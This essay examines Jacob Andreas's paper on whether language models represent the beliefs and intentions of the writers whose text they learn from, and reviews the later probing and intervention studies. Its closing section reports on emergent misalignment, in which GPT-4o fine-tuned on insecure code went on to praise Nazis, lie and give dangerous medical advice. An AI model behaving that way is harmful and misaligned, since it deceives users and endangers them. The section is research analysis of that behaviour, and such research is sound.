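# Jacob Andreas's "Language Models as Agent Models" and what it says about LLM intentions

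## What does the paper claim about language models and the people whose text they learn from?

A language model (LM) assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a text, given the text so far. Formally, it is a conditional distribution p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) over the next token xᵢ. To generate text, one draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. Developers train LMs on huge collections of human writing, much of it from the web, by adjusting the model to give high probability to the tokens that people wrote. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on large language models (LLMs) trained this way.

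In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, asks whether training on text can teach a model anything about the purposes for which people use language. He answers yes, in "a specific, narrow sense". A model that predicts text well can pick up information about the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever probably wrote it, and this information then shapes what the model writes next. The paper appeared in December 2022 in the Findings of EMNLP, a natural language processing conference. It is mostly an argument, supported by one small experiment of his own and his reading of other groups' results.

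### The objection from text alone

Andreas set out to answer the view that text is the wrong kind of evidence for learning meaning. Bender and Koller (2020) state this view precisely in *Climbing towards NLU*. They distinguish the form of language (marks on a page, sounds, bytes) from its meaning, which they define as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to evoke. A communicative intent concerns something outside language. Someone who says "Open the window!", for example, wants a window opened. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. An LM is trained on expressions without the intents that go with them, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn the relation between the two, however much text it gets.

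Their main illustration is a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands, where two stranded English speakers, A and B, exchange messages. The octopus knows no English but is very good at statistics, and in time it can predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and poses as B, and it handles small talk well. But when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's attempt went, the octopus can only send back the sort of praise B used to send, because it does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to. When a bear attacks A and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot help her.

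Bender and Koller accept that the octopus learned something, which they call a reflection of A's and B's communicative intents. But they think it "hopeless" to reconstruct the intents themselves from form alone, without some means of forming and testing hypotheses about them. Andreas accepts their premise that training text contains no direct evidence of its writers' mental states, but he disagrees with them about indirect evidence. He argues that people's beliefs and aims leave regularities in what they write, and that a model that uses those regularities predicts text better.

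The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Bender and Koller ask for a link between words and things that would let the octopus recognise a coconut. Andreas asks only whether an LM can learn how beliefs, desires, intentions and texts are related, and an LM could learn much of that without being able to recognise a coconut.

### How a corpus comes about

Andreas describes what an LM would have to learn using the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model of agents, which he borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman. In this model, an agent has beliefs B about the current state of the world, which one can write as a probability distribution over possible states, and desires D, which one can write as a ranking or weighting of possible future states. From its beliefs and desires, the agent forms intentions I about how to act to reach a state it wants. Its actions change the world, and it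 updates its beliefs based on what it then observes. Some intentions are communicative, meaning that the agent wants to convey something to others so that they will act in ways that serve its desires. An utterance U is an action that comes from a communicative intention.

Andreas also gives a looser test for systems, such as neural networks, that have no separately labelled parts for beliefs and desires. A belief is a part of the system's state that carries a lot of information about the agent's past observations. A desire is a part that is independent of those observations but carries a lot of information about the agent's actions.

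With these terms he describes the origin of a body of text in three steps:

1. Draw an agent with beliefs B and desires D from a population of writers, according to p(B, D).
2. The agent forms a communicative intention that fits its beliefs and desires, according to p(I | B, D).
3. The agent puts the intention into words and produces an utterance, according to p(U | I).

The language model is trained only on the utterances. The writers' beliefs (B), desires (D) and intentions (I) are latent variables, which shaped the data without appearing in it. The model learns a smoothed version of p(U), the distribution of texts from all writers together. Andreas calls this account a simplification. Moods also shape text, people write some things with no particular message in mind, and machines generate part of the web.

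Why would a model that needs only U bother with the rest? Under the three-step account, the best possible prediction of the next token is an average over the intentions the writer might have:

p(next token | text so far) = Σ p(next token | text so far, I) × p(I | text so far), summed over I.

The last factor is a guess about the writer. Since a writer's intentions depend on their beliefs and desires, evidence in the text about any of the three improves the guess, which improves the prediction.

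Andreas gives the example of a sentence that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are". Grammar and general knowledge help a lot in predicting the next word. But suppose the model happens to sample "sentient", and the text now reads "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Few people have ever written this, and the belief is presumably false, so facts about rutabagas are little help. A plausible continuation depends on what else someone who believes rutabagas are sentient would believe.

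In a second example, Andreas prompted an actual model, text-davinci-002, with a story in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat predicted both would fall at the same rate. When the prompt described Pat as someone who had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat predicted the bowling ball would land first, and added an explanation of why this was wrong. The second continuation thus distinguishes Pat's mistaken belief from the narrator's correct one. However, text-davinci-002 is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further with human feedback, so the example does not show what text prediction alone achieves.

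Andreas allows for a gap in the argument here. The equation defines the best predictions but doesn't specify how a network arrives at them. A network might come close by learning many shallow regularities, without anything inside it that deserves to be called a belief. Andreas expects LMs to represent the states of writers because LMs trained on raw text are known to develop internal representations of syntax and of concepts that nobody labelled for them, and he sees no reason why writers' states should be different. This is an argument from analogy, and only experiments on the insides of models can settle whether he is right.

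### The two claims

Andreas states his thesis as two claims, C1 about what LMs represent and C2 about what the representations do.

- C1: while predicting the next word, the LMs of 2022 "sometimes infer approximate, partial representations" of what the writer of the text so far believes, wants and intends, and of the same states in other agents whom the text mentions.
- C2: once the model has inferred these representations, they are "causally linked to LM prediction", and so they stand to the generated text as an intentional agent's state stands to what that agent says or writes.

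C2 is the more demanding of the two, because a network could carry information about an author's opinion without using it to produce text. If C2 holds, changing the network's representation of that opinion should change its text as a change of mind would change a person's writing. Andreas looks for evidence for both in a toy encyclopedia and three published case studies.

Andreas hedges both claims. He says "sometimes" because the inference fails in many cases. He says "approximate, partial" because the experiments, all in English, found only narrow parts of a writer's state that are useful for particular tasks, and no general-purpose representation of what anyone believes or wants. He writes that in contexts where LMs simulate goal-directed behaviour, they have beliefs and goals in the same sense as a robot's motion planner, or a system that builds a map and locates itself on it. He doesn't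 call them human-like. When engineers say that a mapping system "believes" the door is on the left, they mean that some part of its state tracks the door and guides its movements. Neither they nor Andreas imply anything about experience or understanding.

Andreas thought the result was useful even in this limited sense. Many applications need one agent with definite beliefs and goals, but an LM models a population of writers. If training on text yields an approximate map from mental states to language, engineers could start from that map and supply the goals themselves.

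### Whose beliefs they are

The paper's most important point about what an LM believes is in its fourth footnote. Andreas argues there that if a model learned from writers who disagree with one another, there is "no sense in which we should expect" the model as a whole to hold a belief about any proposition. He ascribes beliefs only to the individual agents that the model represents in a given context. He is replying to researchers, including Peter Hase and colleagues in 2021, who had ascribed beliefs to LMs as wholes and tried to make those beliefs more consistent.

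The same LM can continue one text as a believer in sentient rutabagas and another as a botanist. On the paper's view, the question of which one the model agrees with has no answer, though one can still ask what the model represents the author of a particular text as believing. A good model of people who disagree should be expected to produce samples that contradict each other, but a contradiction within a single document is an error, because a document usually has one author whose views roughly fit together.

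A person normally has a belief before writing it down, but an LM starts a text without commitment to any set of beliefs. It draws each token partly by chance, and each one narrows the range of authors who could have written the text. Nothing in the model favoured the claim that rutabagas are sentient until it drew the word "sentient". From then on, Andreas argues, the effect is the same as if the author had held the belief all along, because later text has to fit it.

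The footnote claims more than its premise supports. Writers disagree about a great deal, but almost none deny that cats are mammals, and an LM's output on that subject will be much the same in nearly every context outside jokes and fiction. One could reasonably call this a belief of the model. Andreas would presumably call it a belief that nearly all the modelled agents share, and it is hard to see how we could tell from the output which description is right. The premise is also only about what a model learns from a mixed corpus, and does not cover the further training that developers use to turn an LM into a single assistant.

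### Why models fail, and what became of the remedies

Andreas opens the paper with a language model sample in which the narrator says she never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, then recalls that her mother always made it for her when she was a child. The sentences are grammatical, but no coherent person could have written both. He proposes treating such errors as the model's failure either to infer the author's state or to use that state once inferred. He names three likely causes and suggests a remedy for each.

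The first cause is unlabelled data. An LM has to infer writers' mental states without labelled examples, and decades of work on learning grammars from raw sentences had shown that such learning easily settles on the wrong hidden structure. A few dozen annotated examples helped dramatically in that field, so Andreas suggested labelling some documents with their authors' beliefs and goals, or at least with more detail about the setting in which people wrote them.

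Developers have since taken up the weaker version by labeling training text with its source. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain in front of it for the first 90% of training and left it out for the rest. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model matched an ordinary one while using 33% less data. Scrambled domain names worked as well, which suggests that the model benefits from knowing which documents share a source. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) got a similar saving from fine-grained scores of document quality and none from coarse ones. The Chinese company StepFun has used the practice for a large released model, training it on text that begins with its content type, language, domain and source, according to *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026).

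Labels can also weaken the ability that C1 describes. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained small models on artificial languages in which a hidden choice of grammar stands in for the author. Given the first five tokens of a sentence and no label, a model trained without labels completed it grammatically 81% of the time, while a model trained with full labels on half of its sentences never did. Given fifty tokens, the two models did equally well. A model that often receives the source as a label seems to get less practice at inferring it from a few words.

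Labels for what a writer was thinking are rarer. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*. They had GPT-4o-mini write out the background knowledge and reasoning that might lie behind passages of mathematical web text, then trained a small model on the passages and the inferred thoughts together. It scored 25.4% on a standard mathematics test, against 5.7% after training on the raw text. Training on step-by-step paraphrases gave 19.4%, so much of the gain may come from just having a model rewrite the material. The inferred thoughts are also a model's guesses, and nobody checked them with the writers.

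The second cause was short contexts. In 2022 an LM could take in a few thousand tokens, far too few to hold everything a person believes and wants, and Andreas suggested models that handle short-term and long-term context separately. Context windows have since grown much larger, and the documentation for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists one million tokens. The software around the model now also does something like the split he suggested. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, found that leading models lose little or no accuracy on long tasks when this software keeps condensing the history, typically to between 16,000 and 50,000 tokens.

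However, a model that can take in a long text won't necessarily draw the right inferences from it. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested models on inputs of up to 512,000 tokens. The leading models were nearly perfect at finding a stated fact, but much worse at keeping track of a changing situation or learning a pattern from many examples, such as a simulated conference chair's preferences when ranking papers from their reviews, or a particular chess player's style. Scores on these harder tasks tended to fall as the input grew, even where more examples should have made the pattern clearer. Models are still weak, then, at learning someone's preferences from a long record of their choices, which is close to what C1 is about.

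The third cause was fixed-depth computation. A standard LM performs the same number of steps for every token, but working out how to reach a goal can require a search of any length. Andreas knew of "scratchpads", where the model writes intermediate results into its own text, but worried that they would use up context needed to specify the agent. He pointed instead to designs that vary the amount of computation. Looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly, continue that approach, but scratchpads became the standard solution. Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write long chains of working before they answer, use scratchpads on a large scale. Million-token context windows have made the space this takes up much less of a problem. StepFun's model, trained in this way, scores 85.4% on a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems. On the tasks Yen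 and colleagues designed, however, reasoning models often did worse than their base models because they reached their token limit or oversimplified the problem.

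## What evidence did the paper give in 2022, and how strong was it?

Besides the toy encyclopedia, Andreas relies on three published studies, which cover product reviews, objects in simple stories, and questions that invite false answers. The models in all four experiments are small or old by today's standards. His summaries don't always match the original studies, and the differences matter most for the studies of stories and questions.

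### What probes and interventions can show

Researchers often test whether a network represents something by training a probe, a simple classifier that uses the network's internal activations to predict a property of the text, such as its author's opinion. If the probe predicts correctly on new texts, the activations carry information about that property. The probe's accuracy has to be compared with how well one could guess without the network. Being right 80% of the time is not evidence if always guessing the most common answer would do equally well. A probe also can't show that the network uses the information, as Toshniwal points out in *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022).

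Testing C2 therefore requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations. The researcher also needs to compare the result with how often the unaltered network would have written the same thing. The size of the change matters too, because replacing a large part of a network's state can carry over a lot besides the property of interest.

### An encyclopedia by three types of author

Andreas imagined a world with two sets of propositions, A and B, made up of statements like "cats are mammals". A-type authors believe everything in A, B-type authors believe everything in B, and O-type authors believe everything in both, even when propositions contradict each other. Each author writes an article by listing propositions they believe. He generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, with the three types equally common and no labels identifying the authors. He then trained an LSTM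 on the articles. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read, in this case a vector of 512 numbers.

Of the articles he then sampled from the model, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. A perfect model would have produced almost exactly a third of each. A linear probe on the network's state at the fifth token identified the author's type for 98% of new articles.

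One can work out how good 98% is, although Andreas doesn't do so. Suppose that A and B are the same size and have nothing in common, that authors draw propositions uniformly and independently, and that each proposition is one token. An A-type author is then twice as likely as an O-type author to write any given proposition from A, and a B-type author never writes one. After k propositions that all come from A,

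P(A-type author) = 1 / (1 + 2⁻ᵏ).

This calculation assumes that the three author types are equally common and that O-type authors draw each proposition from A or B with equal probability. If every proposition so far comes from A, the probability that the author is A-type is 2/3 after one proposition and 32/33 after five. The best strategy at the fifth token is to guess A-type if all five propositions come from A, B-type if all five come from B, and O-type otherwise. This is always right about A-type and B-type authors, and wrong about an O-type author only when all five propositions come from the same set, which has a probability of 2/32. The best possible accuracy is therefore (1 + 1 + 30/32) / 3, or about 97.9%. On these assumptions, the probe recovered practically all the information that five propositions give about their author's type.

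For C2, Andreas started the network from the average of its states on A-type articles. It then generated A-type text 89% of the time and O-type text otherwise, compared with 31% A-type articles without this intervention. The effect is large, but the intervention is imprecise because it sets the network's whole state. Earlier text can influence later text in an LSTM only through that state, so it must contain whatever makes the network continue an A-type article with more A-type text. Averaging helps a little because it blurs the details of individual articles and keeps what they have in common.

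The bigger weakness is that an author's "beliefs" in this world are just the set of sentences the author might write. A model that tracks which set the sentences so far came from has learned everything there is to know about the author. These authors also have no goals. Andreas calls the demonstration informal and notes that real writers don't list facts at random. The experiment shows that C1 and C2 can hold for a network trained only on text, provided the text has the structure he describes.

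### The sentiment neuron

Product reviews come fairly close to that structure. They are short, reviewers disagree with one another, and each usually has one overall opinion. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained an LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, one byte at a time. They then trained a classifier on its activations to tell positive from negative reviews, and found that the classifier relied mostly on one unit. A threshold on this unit alone sorted IMDB film reviews with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% using all 4,096 units.

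Andreas writes that the unit predicted the star ratings in the Amazon data with 92% accuracy, but the figure is for the IMDB reviews. This error doesn't weaken his argument, since it means the unit worked on a kind of review the network had not trained on. For comparison, a conventional classifier that used sequences of up to three words and learned from labelled film reviews reached 91.9%, so a review's sentiment is fairly easy to predict from its wording. But the network condensed sentiment into a single number, although it was not trained to detect sentiment.

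Information about sentiment is spread across many units, not just the "sentiment neuron". Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, removed that neuron from the classifier's input, and accuracy on IMDB fell only from 92.3% to 91.8%. On a set of short film reviews, a hundred units picked at random usually did better than the sentiment neuron alone. This is compatible with C1, which doesn't require a representation to occupy a single neuron. It doesn't bear directly on C2 either, since Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron from the classifier's input, not from the network as it generated text. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue more generally that such redundancy makes it hard to generalise from single neurons to whole networks.

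It is less clear that the unit represents an intention. Andreas says it encodes the reviewer's intention to express a positive or negative attitude. Radford and colleagues call it "an online estimate of the local sentiment", meaning that its value rises and falls within a review, but a reviewer's verdict on a product doesn't normally change from sentence to sentence. Donnelly and Roegiest also added the word "Wonderful" to the end of each short film review, and the accuracy of a classifier using all the units fell from 91.8% to 52.2%, close to chance. On long IMDB reviews, accuracy held up after one added word but not after ten. The network's final state largely reflected the tone of the last few words, whereas someone who had worked out what the author thought of the film would not be so easily misled.

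Radford and colleagues tested whether the unit affects writing by holding it at its positive or negative extreme while the network generated reviews. They published about ten samples and did not count how often the reviews had the intended sentiment. Most of the positive samples read like reviews by happy customers. The negative ones describe broken or useless products, but one opens with "Great little item". Radford and colleagues acknowledge that negative samples sometimes contain positive sentences, and suggest this is because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. Given this imbalance, the network would probably write mostly positive reviews without any intervention, so only the negative samples are much evidence of the unit's effect. The samples make it likely that the unit influences sentiment, but they do not show how reliably.

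### Beakers and adventure games

As evidence about beliefs, Andreas used a study he had co-written, *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021). It examined BART and T5, two models that first encode a text as one vector per token and then write a continuation, after training them further on two kinds of text. In TextWorld, a text adventure game, a player explores rooms, opens chests and picks up keys. In Alchemy, a text lists the contents of seven beakers of coloured liquid and then gives instructions to pour, drain or mix them. Much of what is true at any point is only implied. If a chest holds only a key and the player takes it, the chest is now empty, even if the text never says so.

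Li and colleagues trained linear probes to read such facts from the vectors. For T5, the better of the two models, the percentages correct were:

| What the probe had to get right | Probe on T5 | Guessing the most frequent state | Assuming nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object in TextWorld | 96.9 | 81.8 | 74.1 |
| Every object in TextWorld | 53.8 | 1.8 | 9.7 |
| One beaker in Alchemy | 75.5 | 32.4 | 62.7 |
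| Every beaker in Alchemy | 14.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Andreas reports the accuracy as "up to 97%", which is the top left figure. That looks less striking next to the 81.8% achieved without a language model. The figures for whole situations are much lower, but for TextWorld they are stronger evidence, because guessing almost never gets everything right. Much of this success comes from general training on text, since a network trained only on the game texts got at most 14.4% of whole situations right. However, the vectors don't seem to keep a separate record for each object. Probes could read an object's state from the words for a different object almost as well as from its own (93.2% against 94.6% for T5).

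The Alchemy result has held up badly. Kim and Schuster (*Entity Tracking in Language Models*, 2023) pointed out that each instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so most beakers are still in their initial state when the probe examines them. Many others are empty, which is often clear from a single instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker". These easy cases made up 87.6% of the data. The probe was right on 86.8% of them, but on only 3.1% of the cases that required following a beaker through its changes. In Kim and Schuster's cleaner test, which used objects in boxes, GPT-3.5 could track the objects, but GPT-3 and a version of T5 could not. GPT-3.5 had been trained on a lot of code.

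Models have improved since then. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) finds that even models with fewer than a billion parameters can track entities in natural stories, and that large enough models do so more accurately than humans. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) still describes pretrained models' ability to track entities in Kim and Schuster's box task as limited, though better after training on code.

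The intervention in the 2021 study was more careful than the other two. Li and colleagues took two texts with the same starting situation. The first text ended with someone draining beaker A, and the second with someone draining beaker B. The researchers copied the vectors for the description of beaker B from the second text into the first. Neither text had described both beakers as empty, but a model that used these vectors to track the beakers should now write as if both were.

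In the original experiment, 84.5% of T5's continuations and 64.8% of BART's were consistent with the second beaker being empty after such an edit, compared with 40.8% and 21.6% without it. When the models read a text in which someone had drained that beaker, the figures were 87.2% and 87.7%, so the edit worked almost as well as the text for T5 but much less well for BART. Andreas therefore overstates the result when he says the models "never" wrote instructions to pour out a beaker edited to be empty, but it is still good evidence that the vectors influence what the models write.

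But it covers only a simple change, in which one instruction empties one beaker. Toshniwal gave BART, trained in the same way, 100 Alchemy situations and a list of candidate next instructions for each, some of which were impossible to carry out. BART's top choice could be carried out 48% of the time, compared with about 46% for a random pick. He concluded that the model either did not track the state of the beakers or did not use that information. Both results can be true if BART represents the fact that a beaker has just been emptied but makes little use of more complicated information.

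These results also don't establish that the models represent beliefs, because the probes learned to predict what was true in the game or the laboratory. Alchemy has no character whose view of the beakers could differ from the facts. TextWorld comes a little closer to testing belief, because the probes had to separate facts known to be false from facts the player had not yet discovered, and that distinction depends on what someone knows. But the player is never wrong about anything. When belief and fact always agree, a probe that predicts one also predicts the other, so we can't determine from the experiment which of them the model represents. A case like Andreas's own example of Pat and the bowling ball, in which a character expects the wrong thing, could separate them.

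### Professor Smith

Andreas used a test of truthfulness as evidence about desires. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would get wrong because of a common misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. The largest GPT-3 model usually gave a false answer. Andreas considered two explanations. The model may be unable to distinguish true answers from false ones, and produce both in the proportions found in its training data. Or it may be able to distinguish them, and would give more true answers if the text indicated that the author's goal was to inform.

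To decide between them, he compares prompts. The default prompt was a few ordinary quiz questions with correct answers. The "helpful" prompt added that a Professor Smith had been told to research each answer carefully and avoid common myths. The "harmful" prompt contained answers from a conspiracy theorist. Andreas reports that roughly 38% of answers were true with the default prompt, 58% with Professor Smith, and less than 20% with the conspiracy theorist. The original figure for the default prompt is 20.4%, so the apparent effect is much larger than he says.

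Most of it disappears on closer inspection. Lin and colleagues count an answer as true if it avoids saying anything false, which includes "I have no comment". The professor's instructions also told him to give exactly that reply unless he was completely certain. Lin and colleagues therefore also counted answers that were both true and informative. These are their percentages for the largest GPT-3:

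| Prompt | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theorist | 12.5 | 10.9 |
| Default quiz | 20.4 | 18.2 |
| No prompt | 28.9 | 23.4 |
| Blog post | 35.7 | 24.0 |
| Online chat | 47.5 | 23.3 |
| Professor Smith | 58.1 | 21.4 |

The Professor Smith prompt raised the share of true answers by 37.7 percentage points over the default prompt, but only 3.2 of those points came from informative answers. The model gave true and informative answers more often with no prompt than with the Professor Smith prompt. So the prompt mostly made the model decline to answer.

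However, the model seems to have declined more often when it would have been wrong, as a careful author would. About 19% of the informative answers were true with the default prompt, compared with about 34% with Professor Smith. If the model had declined questions regardless of whether it would get them right, the share should have stayed at about 19%, though it may also have corrected some of its answers. The conspiracy theorist gives clearer evidence that a prompt can change the content of the answers. Nearly all the answers with that prompt were informative, and the share that were also true fell from 18.2% to 10.9%.

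The default prompt was also at a disadvantage because, when writing 437 of the questions, Lin and colleagues tested drafts on this same model with that prompt and discarded those it consistently got right. This filtering does not explain the whole gap, however. On the 380 questions they did not filter this way, the model's average truth score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.28 with the default prompt and 0.60 with the Professor Smith prompt.

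Even a large, clean effect would have been weak evidence for C1 and C2, because nobody looked inside the model. Changing a prompt changes the model's input, and any good predictor of text will continue differently after different text. We can't tell from the answers alone whether the model inferred that the author wanted to mislead or to inform, and wrote accordingly, or whether it matched the style of the examples and followed an instruction about when to say "I have no comment".

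### What the four experiments support

The toy encyclopedia supports both claims, but only for authors defined by little more than a list of sentences. In real text, the sentiment neuron is the best evidence for C1, although it tracks only one coarse attitude and the network seems to have judged that attitude largely from recent words. The beaker experiment is the best evidence that a model's representations shape its writing, as C2 requires, but the representations it edited were of the state of beakers rather than an author's state of mind. The results from the TruthfulQA prompts are consistent with both claims but don't test either.

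Andreas worded C1 cautiously, with "sometimes" and "partial", and that was about right for this evidence. C2 was stronger than the evidence supported, because none of the experiments changed a real model's representation of what a writer believed or wanted and then measured how often the text changed to match.

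## What have later experiments shown?

Since 2022, researchers have tested Andreas's claims more directly than his own evidence did. They have looked inside models for representations of truthful authors, of characters who are wrong and of what people want from a message. Several have altered those representations to see whether the output changes. Most of this work is less direct evidence of what text prediction alone can achieve, because it used models that had been through post-training, the later training that turns a base model (an LM trained only to predict text) into an assistant.

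### Truthful and untruthful authors

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, build on Andreas to suggest how a model that learns from writers who disagree could still tell truth from falsehood. Truthful writers may resemble one another in style and in the facts they accept. A model could group them into a persona, a type of author, and use it to predict how a truthful writer would answer questions on any subject.

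Joshi and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions, using questions from TruthfulQA. They used a probe to predict, from Alpaca's activations as it read a question, whether its answer would be true. The best probe scored about 65% on F1, a measure that combines how many cases a classifier finds with how often it is right. That is better than guessing, but far from reliable. The probe could also reach this score without Alpaca inferring anything about an author, because it may just detect the kind of question Alpaca tends to get wrong. Joshi and colleagues think it probably picks up style or false assumptions in the question.

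They also trained Alpaca further on true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest, which concern unrelated facts. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers lowered it to 10%. Practice at answering questions doesn't explain the rise, because training on ordinary quiz questions lowered the share to 24%. Training on a quarter of the true answers worked as well as training on all of them, which suggests that the training drew on something Alpaca had already learned.

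However, a model can exploit superficial patterns in TruthfulQA, such as "no" often being the right answer. On 83 misconceptions from another source, training on true answers raised the share of truthful answers only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31%.

Joshi and colleagues then trained small networks on artificial arithmetic, where they could control which agents produced the data. Each operator had a correct and an incorrect meaning, such as addition and subtraction. In one version, some agents nearly always used the correct meanings and others nearly always used the incorrect ones. In the other, each agent was right about a different set of operators. The network then had to predict how an agent would use an operator it had never seen that agent use. A network trained on the first version predicted that a truthful agent would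 be right again. A network trained on the second predicted that even the most truthful agent would be wrong, because the most similar agent in its training data was wrong about that operator.

We would expect this on Andreas's account, in which a model can learn about authors only if their traits are correlated. Probes could also recover both the correct and the incorrect answer from the network just before it wrote one, whichever kind of agent it was writing as. The network seems to have computed both answers and then selected one. But each equation began with a token naming its agent, so the network never had to infer the kind of author from the writing.

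### Characters who are wrong

The beaker and adventure-game experiments could not separate belief from fact, because nobody in those texts was mistaken. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used stories in which a character can be mistaken. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other.

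Zhu and colleagues trained probes on the attention heads of Mistral-7B, the parts of the network that move information between tokens. Many heads encoded what was really in the pitcher, but only a small group in the middle layers encoded what Noor believed, which the probes read with over 80% accuracy. They then shifted the activations of the most informative heads in the direction that represented "the character believes this, but it is false". Accuracy on questions about false beliefs rose from 33% to 66%, while accuracy on true beliefs fell from 95% to 85%. Shifting the activations in random directions, or in the direction for the character's belief alone, had almost no effect.

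The results for a second model, DeepSeek-7B, are less convincing. Its accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories it got right in both versions rose only from 37% to 38%. The intervention seems mainly to have made DeepSeek favour the outdated answer, whether or not the character had seen the change. For Mistral, that share rose from 31% to 58%, so the intervention did more than replace one bias with another.

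Correct answers on false-belief tests are weak evidence on their own. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) notes in its review of the field that models often fail these tests after minor changes to the stories. Researchers have therefore tried to find out how models arrive at their answers.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how Llama-3-70B tracks characters' beliefs, using 80 simple stories that it understood correctly. In each story, two people fill two containers with different drinks. The model tags each person, container and drink by order of mention and links the tags. To answer a question about what someone believes, it finds the right tag and then looks up the drink. Prakash and colleagues showed this by copying activations from a story where the answer was "tea" into one where the answer was "coffee".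 Copying from the middle layers made the model answer "beer", the other drink in the coffee story, because the activations contained a pointer to a position in the story.

Most of this mechanism would work equally well for questions about who did what. The part specific to belief operates when the story mentions that one person can see the other. The model then creates another tag, which lets it use the observed person's actions when it answers questions about the observer.

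Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, looked for where language models separate a character's beliefs from the facts. In one of their texts, Anna believes a cup is blue, but it is really red. They randomised the order of the two statements so that a model couldn't succeed by repeating the last colour. The model stores believed and real colours in the same way, and altering a stored colour changed answers about reality as strongly as answers about Anna's belief. A separate part of the model's state, active when the question is asked, selects which colour the model gives as its answer. Replacing that part switched the answer from Anna's colour to the real one, or back. Steele and colleagues found this in three model families, including a base model.

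A base model can also develop such machinery while training on text. *Mechanist* (2026) followed Pythia-1B through training and identified attention heads that handle beliefs attributed to other people. Disabling these heads damaged the model's answers about others' beliefs more and more as training went on.

These experiments supply much of the evidence that was missing in 2022. The models represent a character's belief separately from the facts, and changing that representation changes the model's answer. But the beliefs are very simple ones about a drink or the colour of a cup, and the text states them or nearly does. Andreas's claims also cover an author's own outlook, which readers usually have to infer and which affects everything the author writes.

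*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) studied something closer to communicative intentions, using messages from people sharing something they had made. The messages came in pairs, one from a sender who wanted recognition and one from a sender who wanted criticism. Both ended in identical words, and only an earlier clause showed what the sender wanted. A probe on a small Qwen model identified the intention every time, even in phrasings it had not been trained on, while a classifier that only counted words did no better than chance. The probe was 99% accurate on the base version of the same model. When senders gave only indirect clues, such as mentioning that the object was a birthday present, probes on six models were right 87% to 95% of the time, compared with 65% for the word-counting classifier.

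Yet the Qwen model offered unwanted feedback to about a third of the people who wanted recognition. When Kwon strengthened a direction in its activations closely related to the sender's intention, the share of suitable replies rose from 65% to 98%. Three of the six models represented what the sender wanted but often did not use it, which is the gap between C1 and C2. This doesn't refute C2, because the assistant was replying to the sender, not continuing the sender's text, and a person can also understand what someone wants without providing it.

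### Emergent misalignment

Training data can also be evidence about an author. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It makes some sense on Andreas's account, because people who secretly put security holes in code are more likely than others to be malicious, and a model that has learned which traits go together might write as a malicious person on every subject.

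Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for signs of such a person inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations down into many separate features, and compared the features before and after fine-tuning. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned versions suppressed such answers. Fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect as fine-tuning on insecure code, and it also made the feature more active.

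Later work connects such features to the original training text. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for the features' likely origin and found many stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) removed a small persona-related part of one model's activations during fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size changed nothing.

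It is less clear that these features represent a person with beliefs and aims. Wang and colleagues found other features that control misalignment, and these respond to sarcasm, fan fiction and scathing reviews. They may track a tone or a genre, and a model could learn a villain's manner of speaking without representing what the villain wants.

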